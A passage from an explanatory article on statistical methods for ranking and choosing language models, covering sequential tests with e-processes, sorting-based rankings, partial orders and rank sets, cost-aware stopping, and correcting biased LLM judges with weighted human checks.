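In practice, the probabilities are unknown, so Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, predict them from the prompts and earlier verdicts, without seeing the answers. Only the two models being compared then have to answer the chosen prompt. This approach was modestly better than choosing prompts at random, needing fewer verdicts in 57% to 59% of trials on three datasets.

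Choosing prompts on which the two answers shared the fewest word sequences did worse than random choice, beating it in only 41% to 44% of trials. Other methods that choose prompts by differences in wording, such as LLM Selector, may have the same problem, though LLM Selector compares many models at once. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied the related problem of testing one model until its score is certain enough. They also found that uniform sampling sometimes beat more adaptive rules on synthetic data.

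The method with the language-model predictor identified the right winner in 92%, 86% and 97% of trials on the three datasets. The dataset with the 86% result had fewer than 100 verdicts per pair. A pair with a 60–40 split needs about 149 verdicts, so many tests on that dataset probably ran out of data before reaching the threshold, and the guarantee covers only tests that reach it.

### Sorting the models

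To rank all the models, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues run a standard sorting algorithm and use the pairwise test for each comparison. Merge sort, for example, splits the models into two groups, sorts each group, and then combines them by repeatedly comparing the best model left in each. For 20 models, it requires at most 69 pairwise tests, compared with 190 to test every pair. It can skip the other pairs because it relies on the assumption that if A beats B and B beats C, then A belongs above C.

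Each decision can go wrong, so the team has to divide its allowed error among them. It doesn't know in advance which pairs the algorithm will request, but it can split a total error of 5% equally over all 190 pairs. This raises the threshold for each pair from 20 to 3,800, which takes about 2.75 times as many comparisons because the number needed grows with the logarithm of the threshold.

Dividing the allowed error unequally among pairs reduces the number of comparisons needed. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use a small pilot sample to estimate how quickly evidence will build up for each pair, then allow more error on the slower pairs. If the total error is the only limit, a pair with a 60–40 split gets about four times the allowance of one with a 70–30 split. They also set a second limit that counts an error less if the two models are close, because swapping nearly equal models does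 little harm to the ranking.

This guarantees that, with the chosen probability, the ranking matches the one the same algorithm would produce if every decision were correct. When preferences form cycles, that ranking can depend on which pairs the algorithm requests. The researchers found many cycles in their data, so they had no correct ranking to compare against. Instead, they measured how well each ranking agreed with the pairwise verdicts. A random order scores about 50% on this measure.

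They used about 140,000 human verdicts from Arena, 16,000 from PPE, a second collection of Arena votes, and 63,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. From each set, they ranked a group of models in which every pair had been compared. The table gives the agreement and, in brackets, the share of available verdicts used.

| Method | Arena, 46 models | PPE, 19 models | UltraFeedback, 17 models |
|---|---|---|---|
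| Quicksort, unequal error split | 61.0% (9.7%) | 59.3% (21.8%) | 74.7% (6.8%) |
| Merge sort, unequal error split | 60.1% (9.7%) | 58.3% (21.7%) | 74.5% (7.6%) |
| Quicksort, same error for each pair | 61.9% (15.0%) | 58.4% (29.7%) | 74.9% (11.5%) |
| Merge sort, same error for each pair | 60.8% (14.4%) | 59.2% (28.1%) | 75.0% (12.2%) |
| Active Ranking | 59.8% (72.9%) | 57.4% (51.8%) | 65.4% (64.8%) |
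| Bradley-Terry on all verdicts | 62.6% (100%) | 59.8% (100%) | 75.0% (100%) |

The two proposed versions therefore needed about 7% to 22% of the verdicts. Most of that reduction came from sorting and early stopping, since the versions with the same error for each pair needed only 12% to 30%. The same sorting algorithms with a different rule for choosing prompts needed 17% to 31%.

The loss in quality was small but varied by dataset. Quicksort with the unequal split achieved 99% of Bradley-Terry's improvement over a random order on UltraFeedback, but 87% on Arena. The percentages of verdicts used depend on how many verdicts each dataset contained, so a team can't apply them to its own budget. The experiments limited the error rate to 5% for each comparison, which is much weaker than a 5% limit for the whole ranking.

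### Why a full ranking costs more

Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, treat both finding the best model and ranking all of them as sorting models into groups. Their Active Ranking algorithm compares each model with random opponents until it can confidently assign the model to a group. To find the best model, it uses one group for that model and one for the rest, and for a full ranking it gives each model its own group.

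The number of groups determines which gaps matter. To find the best model, the team only has to separate the winner from every other model, but for a full ranking it has to separate each model from its nearest neighbor. The next table applies the 1/Δ² rule, without constants, to five models.

| Rank | Average win rate | To find the best | To rank all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 | 100 | 100 |
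| 2 | 0.53 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 83 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 69 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 10 | 25 |
| Total | | 362 | 30,125 |

The full ranking takes about 83 times as many comparisons, and the three middle models account for almost all of them. Sorting doesn't avoid these comparisons, because the algorithm has to compare every pair of neighbors directly. Comparisons with a third model can't determine which neighbor is better.

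Heckel and colleagues prove that assuming preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model can reduce the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor, unless some models beat others almost every time. Their algorithm is very conservative. With 20 models and an allowed error of 5%, even after 10,000 comparisons of each model, it separates two models only if their observed win rates are about 0.14 apart. This may be one reason it used so many verdicts in the tests above.

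Khosravi and Huo's results on real benchmark scores also show that a narrower question can require much less evaluation. They needed 6.2% of the full evaluation on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, to determine whether each of 395 models was in the top three. Ordering the leaders took much longer. Halfway through MMLU, their method had established only half of the true orderings among the 20 highest-scoring models, and halfway through another test, ARC-Challenge, it had established almost none.

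### What to report when models are nearly equal

If two models are exactly equal, an e-process with a 5% error limit will run forever at least 95% of the time, so the team needs a rule for giving up. Arviv and colleagues suggest stopping when the difference clearly lies within a margin set in advance, or when a difference large enough to matter has become unlikely.

The team can also use bets to test for a practical tie. Suppose it regards A and B as equal if A's win rate is between 0.45 and 0.55. It runs one bet against the hypothesis that the rate is at least 0.55 and another against the hypothesis that it is at most 0.45. Once both bets have reached 20, the team can report a tie with at most a 5% chance of error.

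Draws are very useful here, because they show that the models are close. If the models are equal and never draw, each bet needs about 600 comparisons. If they draw 90% of the time, a well-chosen bet needs only about 75. (For the first hypothesis, a draw multiplies the wealth by about 1.07, a win for A by 0.37 and a loss by 1.77.)

Many published ties are weaker than this and mean only that the evaluator could not tell the models apart. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) ranks models on tasks such as summarization and translation, scored from 0 to 1. Its method uses earlier models' results to estimate how hard each item is. It then keeps testing neighbors in the ranking until their order is established with 95% confidence, and reports a tie if the budget runs out first. When either of two models would be suitable for the next test, it favors the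 cheaper one.

In tests on groups of four models, the method used about 2% of the items. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.75 with those from the full data, compared with 0.62 for the same number of random items. The 2% excludes the work of estimating item difficulty, which the savings offset only after about 70 models.

Balkır and colleagues' method was right 99% of the time when it named a winner, but it reported ties for 51% of pairs, compared with 26% using the full data. The method also doesn't correct for repeated checks or for the number of pairs. They calculate that with five models, the chance of at least one wrongly ordered pair could reach 18%.

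Another option is a *partial order*, which ranks one model above another only where the evidence supports it. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents this order as a graph, with an arrow from the better model to the worse one in each ranked pair. Its method, BB-EDGE, keeps the chance of ever drawing a false arrow below a set limit, even if the evaluator updates the graph after every run of the benchmark.

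On GSM8K, the school math benchmark, BB-EDGE ordered 41 of 45 pairs among ten models after two full runs. After 20 runs, it could not separate three of the models. An ordinary ranking does not show this uncertainty, and in 9 of the 20 runs the ranking from that run alone differed from the ranking over all 20. The evaluator can also require a minimum lead. When the minimum was one percentage point, the graph no longer had an arrow from the top model to the second, because the lead was only 0.7 points. On ACEBench, a test of tool use, the graph showed no single best model because BB-EDGE could not separate the top two. These results come from benchmark scores and apply only to the questions in each benchmark.

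A partial order also gives each model a *rank set*, similar to Arena's rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models shown to be better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number shown to be worse than it. If the team can't separate the middle three models in the five-model example, it should report rank 1 for the first, ranks 2 to 4 for each of the middle three, and rank 5 for the last.

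Khosravi and Huo's method gives rank sets that, with a chosen probability, are all correct at every check. For each possible ordering of the models, including ties, it averages the e-processes that should stay small if that ordering is true. It discards the ordering when the average reaches 1/α, then reports what is true in all the remaining orderings. In the simulation with six equal models, it produced a false claim in 1.6% of runs. Eight models have 545,835 possible orderings, so larger groups need a shortcut.

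This method requires scores between 0 and 1 on the same prompts for every model still in the evaluation. Wins, draws and losses against a common baseline would qualify, but duels between the models would not. Khosravi and Huo tested the method only on benchmark scores. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Online Ranking of Large Language Models* (2026) describes SERPANT, a method for duels that builds a partial order from human preferences and chooses pairs as in a tournament.

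SERPANT divides the allowed error equally among all ordered pairs. With 20 models there are 380 pairs, so the threshold for each rises from 20 to 7,600. At a 60–40 split, a pair then needs about 444 decisive comparisons instead of about 149.

How draws are scored can also change a rank set. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues, 2024) gives neither model credit for a draw, so each model's score is its share of wins. Under that rule, X from the earlier example, with 30 wins and 60 draws, would score 0.30 instead of 0.60. The paper's guarantee applies only to a large sample of fixed size, so it doesn't cover repeated checks.

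### Stopping when more evidence is not worth its cost

A team that only needs to choose a model may not need to prove that the model is the best. GittinsEval, which Xie and colleagues published in September 2026, stops when further evaluation would cost more than it is likely to gain. It is designed to maximize the expected score of the chosen model minus the total cost of testing, the kind of trade-off Chick and colleagues recommend.

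The team has to express cost in units of score to subtract one from the other. In the main experiments with equal prices, one evaluation cost 0.01 percentage points of score, so a batch of eight cost 0.08 percentage points, or 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose we know the leader's win rate is 0.60 and estimate a rival's at 0.58. The next batch will move the rival's estimate up or down, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The rival has a 16% chance of overtaking the leader, and being able to switch to it raises the expected win rate of our chosen model by about 0.0017. The batch is worth running if we require an average gain of at least 0.0008, but not if we require 0.002, at least if it is the last batch.

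GittinsEval also accounts for later batches. For each candidate, it calculates a Gittins index, which is the lowest guaranteed score the team would accept instead of testing that candidate further. The index is higher if the candidate's estimated score is high or uncertain, or if testing it takes few resources. GittinsEval tests the candidate with the highest index next, and stops when it has already tested that candidate on every prompt.

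If the team has to choose earlier, GittinsEval recommends the candidate with the highest estimate minus one standard deviation. This lowers the chance of picking a model that merely looks good after a few prompts.

Xie and colleagues prove that the exact stopping rule is the best possible on average if scores behave as if normally distributed, results for one candidate give no information about another, and the team can choose only a candidate it has fully tested. The proof doesn't cover early recommendations or limit the probability of choosing the wrong model.

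They tested GittinsEval on GSM8K, on PIQA, on preference scores for 152 models from AlpacaEval, and on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Each MMLU subject had 1,500 combinations of model and prompt wording. GittinsEval typically stopped at 1% to 10% of the cost of a full evaluation, when its recommendations had mostly stopped improving. The only other method with a stopping rule generally spent more. On MMLU subjects with few questions, however, GittinsEval sometimes chose slightly worse candidates than methods that test each one more fully.

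Some of these results may be hard to reproduce on a new problem. The stronger version of GittinsEval started with information about average scores from the same data. A team with a new problem would have to get that information from related tasks or a separate sample. Xie and colleagues also chose the cost setting after trying several on the same benchmarks.

The low percentages depend partly on the number of candidates, because GittinsEval can't stop until it has tested at least one of them on every prompt. With 152 candidates, that is 0.7% of the full evaluation, but with 20 it is 5%. The team with 1,000 judgments and several thousand prompts would run out of judgments before reaching this point. It would have to use a smaller pool of prompts or rely on the early recommendation.

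## When the judge is biased

An e-process limits the risk of stopping on a lucky streak, but it doesn't correct for bias in the judge's verdicts. If the judge favors one model's style, collecting more comparisons reduces random error but leaves that bias in place.

Suppose A and B have true win rates of 0.60 and 0.55 against the baseline, as judged by the people the team wants to please. The judge favors B's longer, more polished answers, which raises B's measured win rate to 0.63. If 20% of verdicts are draws and each model gets its own prompts, the normal approximation gives these chances of picking A.

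| Comparisons of each model | Unbiased judge | Biased judge |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 79% | 31% |
| 420 | 95% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 6% |
| 5,000 | Nearly 100% | 0.03% |

After 5,000 comparisons of each, the 95% interval for B's lead runs from about 0.013 to 0.047, so the team would have every statistical reason to choose the wrong model. A 5% error limit still holds, but only for the question of which model the judge prefers. (The same goes for the tests of LLM Selector, which relied on language-model judges.)

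### Biases that cancel and biases that do not

Let b be the amount that the judge adds to a model's true win rate μ. Then

judged gap = (μ_A − μ_B) + (b_A − b_B)

In the example, the measured gap between A and B is 0.05 − 0.08 = −0.03. If the judge had added 0.08 to both models, A would have 0.68 and B 0.63, and the choice would be the same as without bias. A bias reverses the choice only if it favors B over A by more than the true gap, so a smaller bias is enough when the models are close.

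A judge's preference for whichever answer comes first usually doesn't change the ranking if the order is random. Suppose the judge picks the first answer regardless of quality in 30% of duels. A true win rate of p then becomes 0.7p + 0.15, which shrinks every lead by 30% but keeps the models in the same order. The team needs about twice as many duels to compensate. If some models appear first more often than others, the preference can make the ranking wrong.

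Biases about style are harder to cancel because models differ in style. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company comparing customer-support agents in several languages, using a judge that overrates wordy English answers and underrates concise answers in other languages. Judges may also favor the style of particular models, including their own.

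### Why cheap verdicts alone can fail

Ao and colleagues prove that if a judge's bias can differ between models in any way, no procedure can guarantee a good choice from the judge's scores alone, even with unlimited scores. Their proof uses two models, called M and N here, that look identical to the judge.

| | True score when the judge gives 0 | True score when the judge gives 1 | Judge's average | True average |
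|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| N | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The judge gives each model 0 half the time and 1 half the time. A team that doesn't know which of its two candidates is M sees two streams of coin flips whichever one is M. Any rule for choosing between them must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

This is a worst case, and a team often knows something about its judge. If it is confident that the judge shifts each model's win rate by at most 0.04 up or down, two models' biases can differ by at most 0.08. With enough comparisons to rule out chance, the team can then trust that a model with a judged lead well above 0.08 is better. It could use the cheap judge to drop models that trail by more than that, and pay people to decide among the rest.

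### Correcting the judge with human checks

Ao and colleagues' remedy is to have the judge score every answer and have people check some of them. Let F be the judge's score, Y the score a person would give, and π the probability of a human check. A is 1 if the check takes place and 0 if not. Each comparison then contributes

F + (A/π)(Y − F)

and a model's estimated win rate is the average of these values. Suppose the judge declares ten wins that people would call draws, and each has a 10% chance of a check. On average, people check one of the ten. That one contributes 1 − 0.5/0.1 = −4 and the other nine contribute 1 each, so the average is 0.5, the correct score for a draw. PULSE corrects its predicted scores in a similar way.

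The weight 1/π lets the team check some verdicts more often than others without biasing the estimate. Suppose the judge gives a model wins on half the prompts and losses on the other half. People would score the model 0.9 on average on the judged wins and 0.3 on the judged losses, so its true win rate is 0.60. If the team checks 10% of the wins and 50% of the losses, the plain average of the human scores is 0.40. Adding the plain average of the corrections to the judge's 0.50 gives 0.73. More checks at these rates would not remove either error, but weighting each correction by 1/π makes the estimate converge to 0.60.

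For this to work, the team must record the probability of checking each comparison when it decides whether to check it, and every kind of comparison must have some chance of being checked. The decision can depend on the prompt and the judge's verdict, but not on what the person would say.

The amount saved depends on how often the judge agrees with people. If σ² is the variance of the human scores and π is constant, the variance of each corrected value is

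σ² + (1/π − 1) × E[(Y − F)²]

Suppose σ² = 0.19, people check 10% of comparisons, and the judge disagrees with the human checkers on one comparison in ten. Suppose also that in half of these disagreements only one side calls a draw, and in the other half they pick opposite winners. The variance is then about 0.75, so the team needs four times as many comparisons as with human verdicts alone. People check only a tenth of them, so the human work falls by 60%. If the disagreement rate rises to one in three, about the rate for GDPval's automated grader, the team needs 10.9 times as many comparisons as without a judge, and 9% more human verdicts.

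The team can avoid that loss by using the judge's verdict to predict the human one, instead of accepting it as correct. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes AAELI, which learns how to use the outputs of several judges and corrects them with random human checks. In tests, the researchers raised all the judges' scores, gave the judges nearly identical errors, or made them all fail on the same 8% of cases. The error guarantee held each time because it depends on the random checks, not on the judges' accuracy. AAELI also needed fewer human labels than the other methods. These tests covered estimation, not the choice of a best model.

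In the test with nearly identical errors, the correlation between the judges' errors rose from about 0.16 to 0.82. If the judges' errors were equally large, averaging five judges would cut the error variance by 67% at the lower correlation but by only 14% at the higher one. Averaging would not reduce a bias that all five share, so a panel of judges cannot replace human checks.

### Choosing models and checks together

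Ao and colleagues' algorithm, PP-LUCB, decides which models to compare, which verdicts to check and when to stop. It uses *confidence sequences*, which are confidence intervals that, with a chosen probability, all contain the true value at every step, so the team can look at them as often as it likes. PP-LUCB keeps one sequence for each model's average judge score and another for its average correction, and adds their widths.

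In each round, PP-LUCB samples the model with the highest corrected estimate and its strongest challenger, the other model whose interval reaches highest. It stops when the leader's whole interval lies above all the others. For the human checks, it aims for a probability proportional to

√E[(Y − F)²]

for that model and kind of prompt, subject to a minimum. If squared disagreements average 0.25 on one kind of prompt and 0.05 on another, PP-LUCB should check the first kind about 2.2 times as often.

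This rule makes each estimate as precise as possible for a given rate of checks. That is not quite the same goal as finding the best model, so the rule can use checks on a disagreement that doesn't affect which model is ahead.

The intervals are also very wide. In the version of March 2026, the half-width after n comparisons of a model is

1.7 × √(v × (ln ln 2v + 0.72 ln(5.2/α))) / n

where α is the allowed error divided by twice the number of models. For the judge's average, v is n/4. For the correction it is n/π², with π now the minimum check rate. With 20 models, a 5% error limit and a minimum rate of 10%, the correction's interval still extends about 1.6 in each direction after 1,000 comparisons of a model, although win rates only run from 0 to 1. The January version used a formula that adapts to the size of the observed corrections.

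### Tests of the correction

The January experiments used artificial scores, with a human check costing 20 times as much as a judge's score. When the best model led by 0.1, the average cost was 1,552 with a uniform 10% of scores checked and 809 with the checks concentrated where the judge was least reliable. A procedure with no human checks never identified the best model. That result does not show that bias can reverse the models' order, because the judge had the same bias of 0.1 toward every model, which leaves the order unchanged.

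The costs are also hard to reconcile with the published intervals. A cost of 1,552 corresponds to about 520 comparisons at a 10% check rate. Even if all of them had gone to the two leading models, the interval for each model's judge average would be about ±0.13, too wide to establish a lead of 0.1.

The most striking result in the March version comes from its customer-support study, in which Ao and colleagues compared three combinations of model and prompt for sorting support tickets by urgency. PP-LUCB chose the best one in 40 of 40 trials while people checked only 10% of the results. But the task was easy because the score penalized long outputs, which put the winner 0.17 ahead even though all three combinations were about equally accurate. The judge also saw the correct urgency level before grading, which a judge in normal use would not. The data were scores, with no duels or draws. With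 at most 200 steps, the formula again gives intervals too wide to separate the leaders, so the trials show that the combination with the highest estimate was the best one, but not that the stopping rule works.

The same version includes a test on wins, draws and losses, which went much worse. It used human verdicts on six models from MT-Bench and a language model as the cheap judge. PP-LUCB named the best model in 32% of 40 trials, compared with 17% for a random guess, and no trial met the stopping rule within 200 steps. Accuracy rose from 20% when people checked 5% of verdicts to 45% when they checked half. (The paper reports ten trials at each rate, which could not produce 45%, so the exact figures are doubtful.)

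In November, Ao and colleagues published a revised version with less encouraging results. They ran PP-LUCB 1,000 times on four artificial models with true scores of 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.50. After 2,000 rounds, no run had stopped and the average interval was 11 wide. The recommendations were still good, on average only 0.013 below the best.

The revised MT-Bench test used a pool of 2,039 human verdicts and stopped when it could guarantee that its chosen model was within 0.05 of the best. To handle draws, it split each verdict into two yes-or-no questions, whether the model won and whether it won or drew, and averaged the answers. The table gives the average cost, counting a human verdict as 1 and a judge's verdict as 0.01.

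| How the procedure chose human verdicts | Cost |
|---|---|
| By expected progress toward the decision, without the judge | 1,133 |
| By expected progress toward the decision, with the judge | 1,098 |
| By how unreliable the judge seemed | 1,539 |

Using the judge therefore reduced the number of human verdicts needed by only 3%, and the rule that concentrates on the judge's unreliable verdicts required 36% more human verdicts than ignoring the judge. Even the best procedure needed over half the human verdicts in the pool.

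Skipping prompts that could not affect the choice reduced the number of labels needed by more. In another test, four configurations of two language models sorted 385 banking questions by topic, and all four gave the same answer to 338 of them. Finding a configuration within a percentage point of the best took 222 human labels when the procedure drew from all the questions, but 28 when it drew from the 47 on which the answers differed. Using the configurations' answers, their confidence scores and the earlier labels to choose among those 47 reduced the number to 24. Each label grades every candidate, as Select-LLM's reference answers do, whereas a verdict on a duel compares only two.

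All of these methods treat the human verdict as correct. But people have different tastes and often disagree, so which model counts as best still depends on who does the checking.

### Modeling the judge's tastes

A team without human checks might try to estimate the judge's tastes from the verdicts and subtract them. It could extend the Bradley-Terry model so that the log-odds of the judge preferring model i to model j are

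(θᵢ − θⱼ) + γs + β(xᵢ − xⱼ)

Here θ is a model's quality and x is the average length of its answers. The variable s is 1 if i's answer comes first and −1 if j's does. The coefficients γ and β measure how strongly position and length bias the judge.

The team can estimate γ by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders, but it cannot estimate β from verdicts alone, however many it collects. This is because adding cxᵢ to every model's quality and subtracting c from β leaves all the predictions unchanged. Suppose B's answers are 100 words longer than A's and the judge prefers B 53% of the time, which is a log-odds of 0.12. B could be better by 0.12, with length making no difference. Or the extra length could add 0.32 to the log-odds while B is worse by 0.20, in which case a judge indifferent to length would prefer A 55% of the time.

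A Bayesian analysis will still return an answer, but its prior determines how much of the lead it attributes to length. If the prior treats quality as unrelated to length, and the better models do write longer answers, the correction will remove part of their real advantage. The team needs information from outside the verdicts, such as human checks. The team could also pad some answers without adding anything useful and measure how often the judge prefers the padded version.

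### Judges that declare too many ties

A judge can also lose information by giving equal grades to answers that differ in quality. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied this with 5,000 Arena prompts and four answers to each. GPT-5 graded each answer separately from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, so 67% of pairs of answers to the same prompt had equal grades, compared with 16% in the reference scores. Choosing the answer with the highest grade, breaking ties at random, achieved only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have made.

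Direct comparison recovered much of the loss. GPT-5 declared ties on 60% of 7,000 pairs when it graded the answers separately, but on only 4% when it compared them directly. The share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61%. Where the grades had tied but the reference scores differed, the direct verdicts were right about 79% of the time. The gain was less consistent in stricter tests with four answers.

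This study is about choosing the best answer to a single prompt, not the best model. Landesberg notes that measures of overall agreement can still be suitable for comparing models over many prompts, because averaging can reveal a difference that most of the prompts don't show. If a judge randomly misses 60% of the real differences between two closely matched models, their order stays the same, but the team needs 2.5 times as many duels.

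Ties can still reverse the order if the judge misses one model's strengths more often than the other's. Suppose A's answer is better on 30 of 100 prompts, usually because it is more accurate, and B's is better on 25, usually because it reads better. If the judge overlooks a third of A's advantages and calls those prompts draws, B leads by 25 to 20.

Telling the judge to avoid ties carries a similar risk. In the March MT-Bench test, the instructions said that ties should make up less than 5% of verdicts. If a judge with such instructions picked B on 26 of the 45 prompts where the models are really equal, and A on the other 19, B would win 51 to 49.

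### When a few votes decide the winner

A few unreliable verdicts can decide a close comparison. Suppose a judge compares finalists A and B 1,000 times and reports 50 wins for A, 40 for B and 910 draws. Removing 11 of A's wins would put B ahead, and so would reversing six of them. The total of 1,000 makes the result look more solid than it is, because only 90 verdicts favor either model.

More votes don't necessarily solve the problem. If A wins 501,000 of a million decisive votes, its lead is two standard errors, which would usually count as significant. Yet removing 2,001 of A's wins, or 0.2% of the votes, would change the leader. With ten million votes and the same win rate, the lead would be more than six standard errors, but removing 0.2% of the votes would still be enough to change the leader. On a leaderboard that uses Bradley-Terry scores, votes against other models also affect the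 order, so the votes whose removal changes the leader may not be between the top two models.

The winner may still be the best model even if removing 0.2% of the votes can change the result. Someone would have to choose those votes to hurt the leader, and removing 0.2% at random would almost never do this. Careless visitors who vote at random also favor neither model on average. But votes that all lean the same way can produce a wrong winner, for example when a group of visitors recognizes and supports one model, or when a judge overrates it on one type of prompt. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this bias. An evaluator who announces a winner should therefore also report how many votes would have to change to overturn the result, and read a sample of those votes if the number is small.
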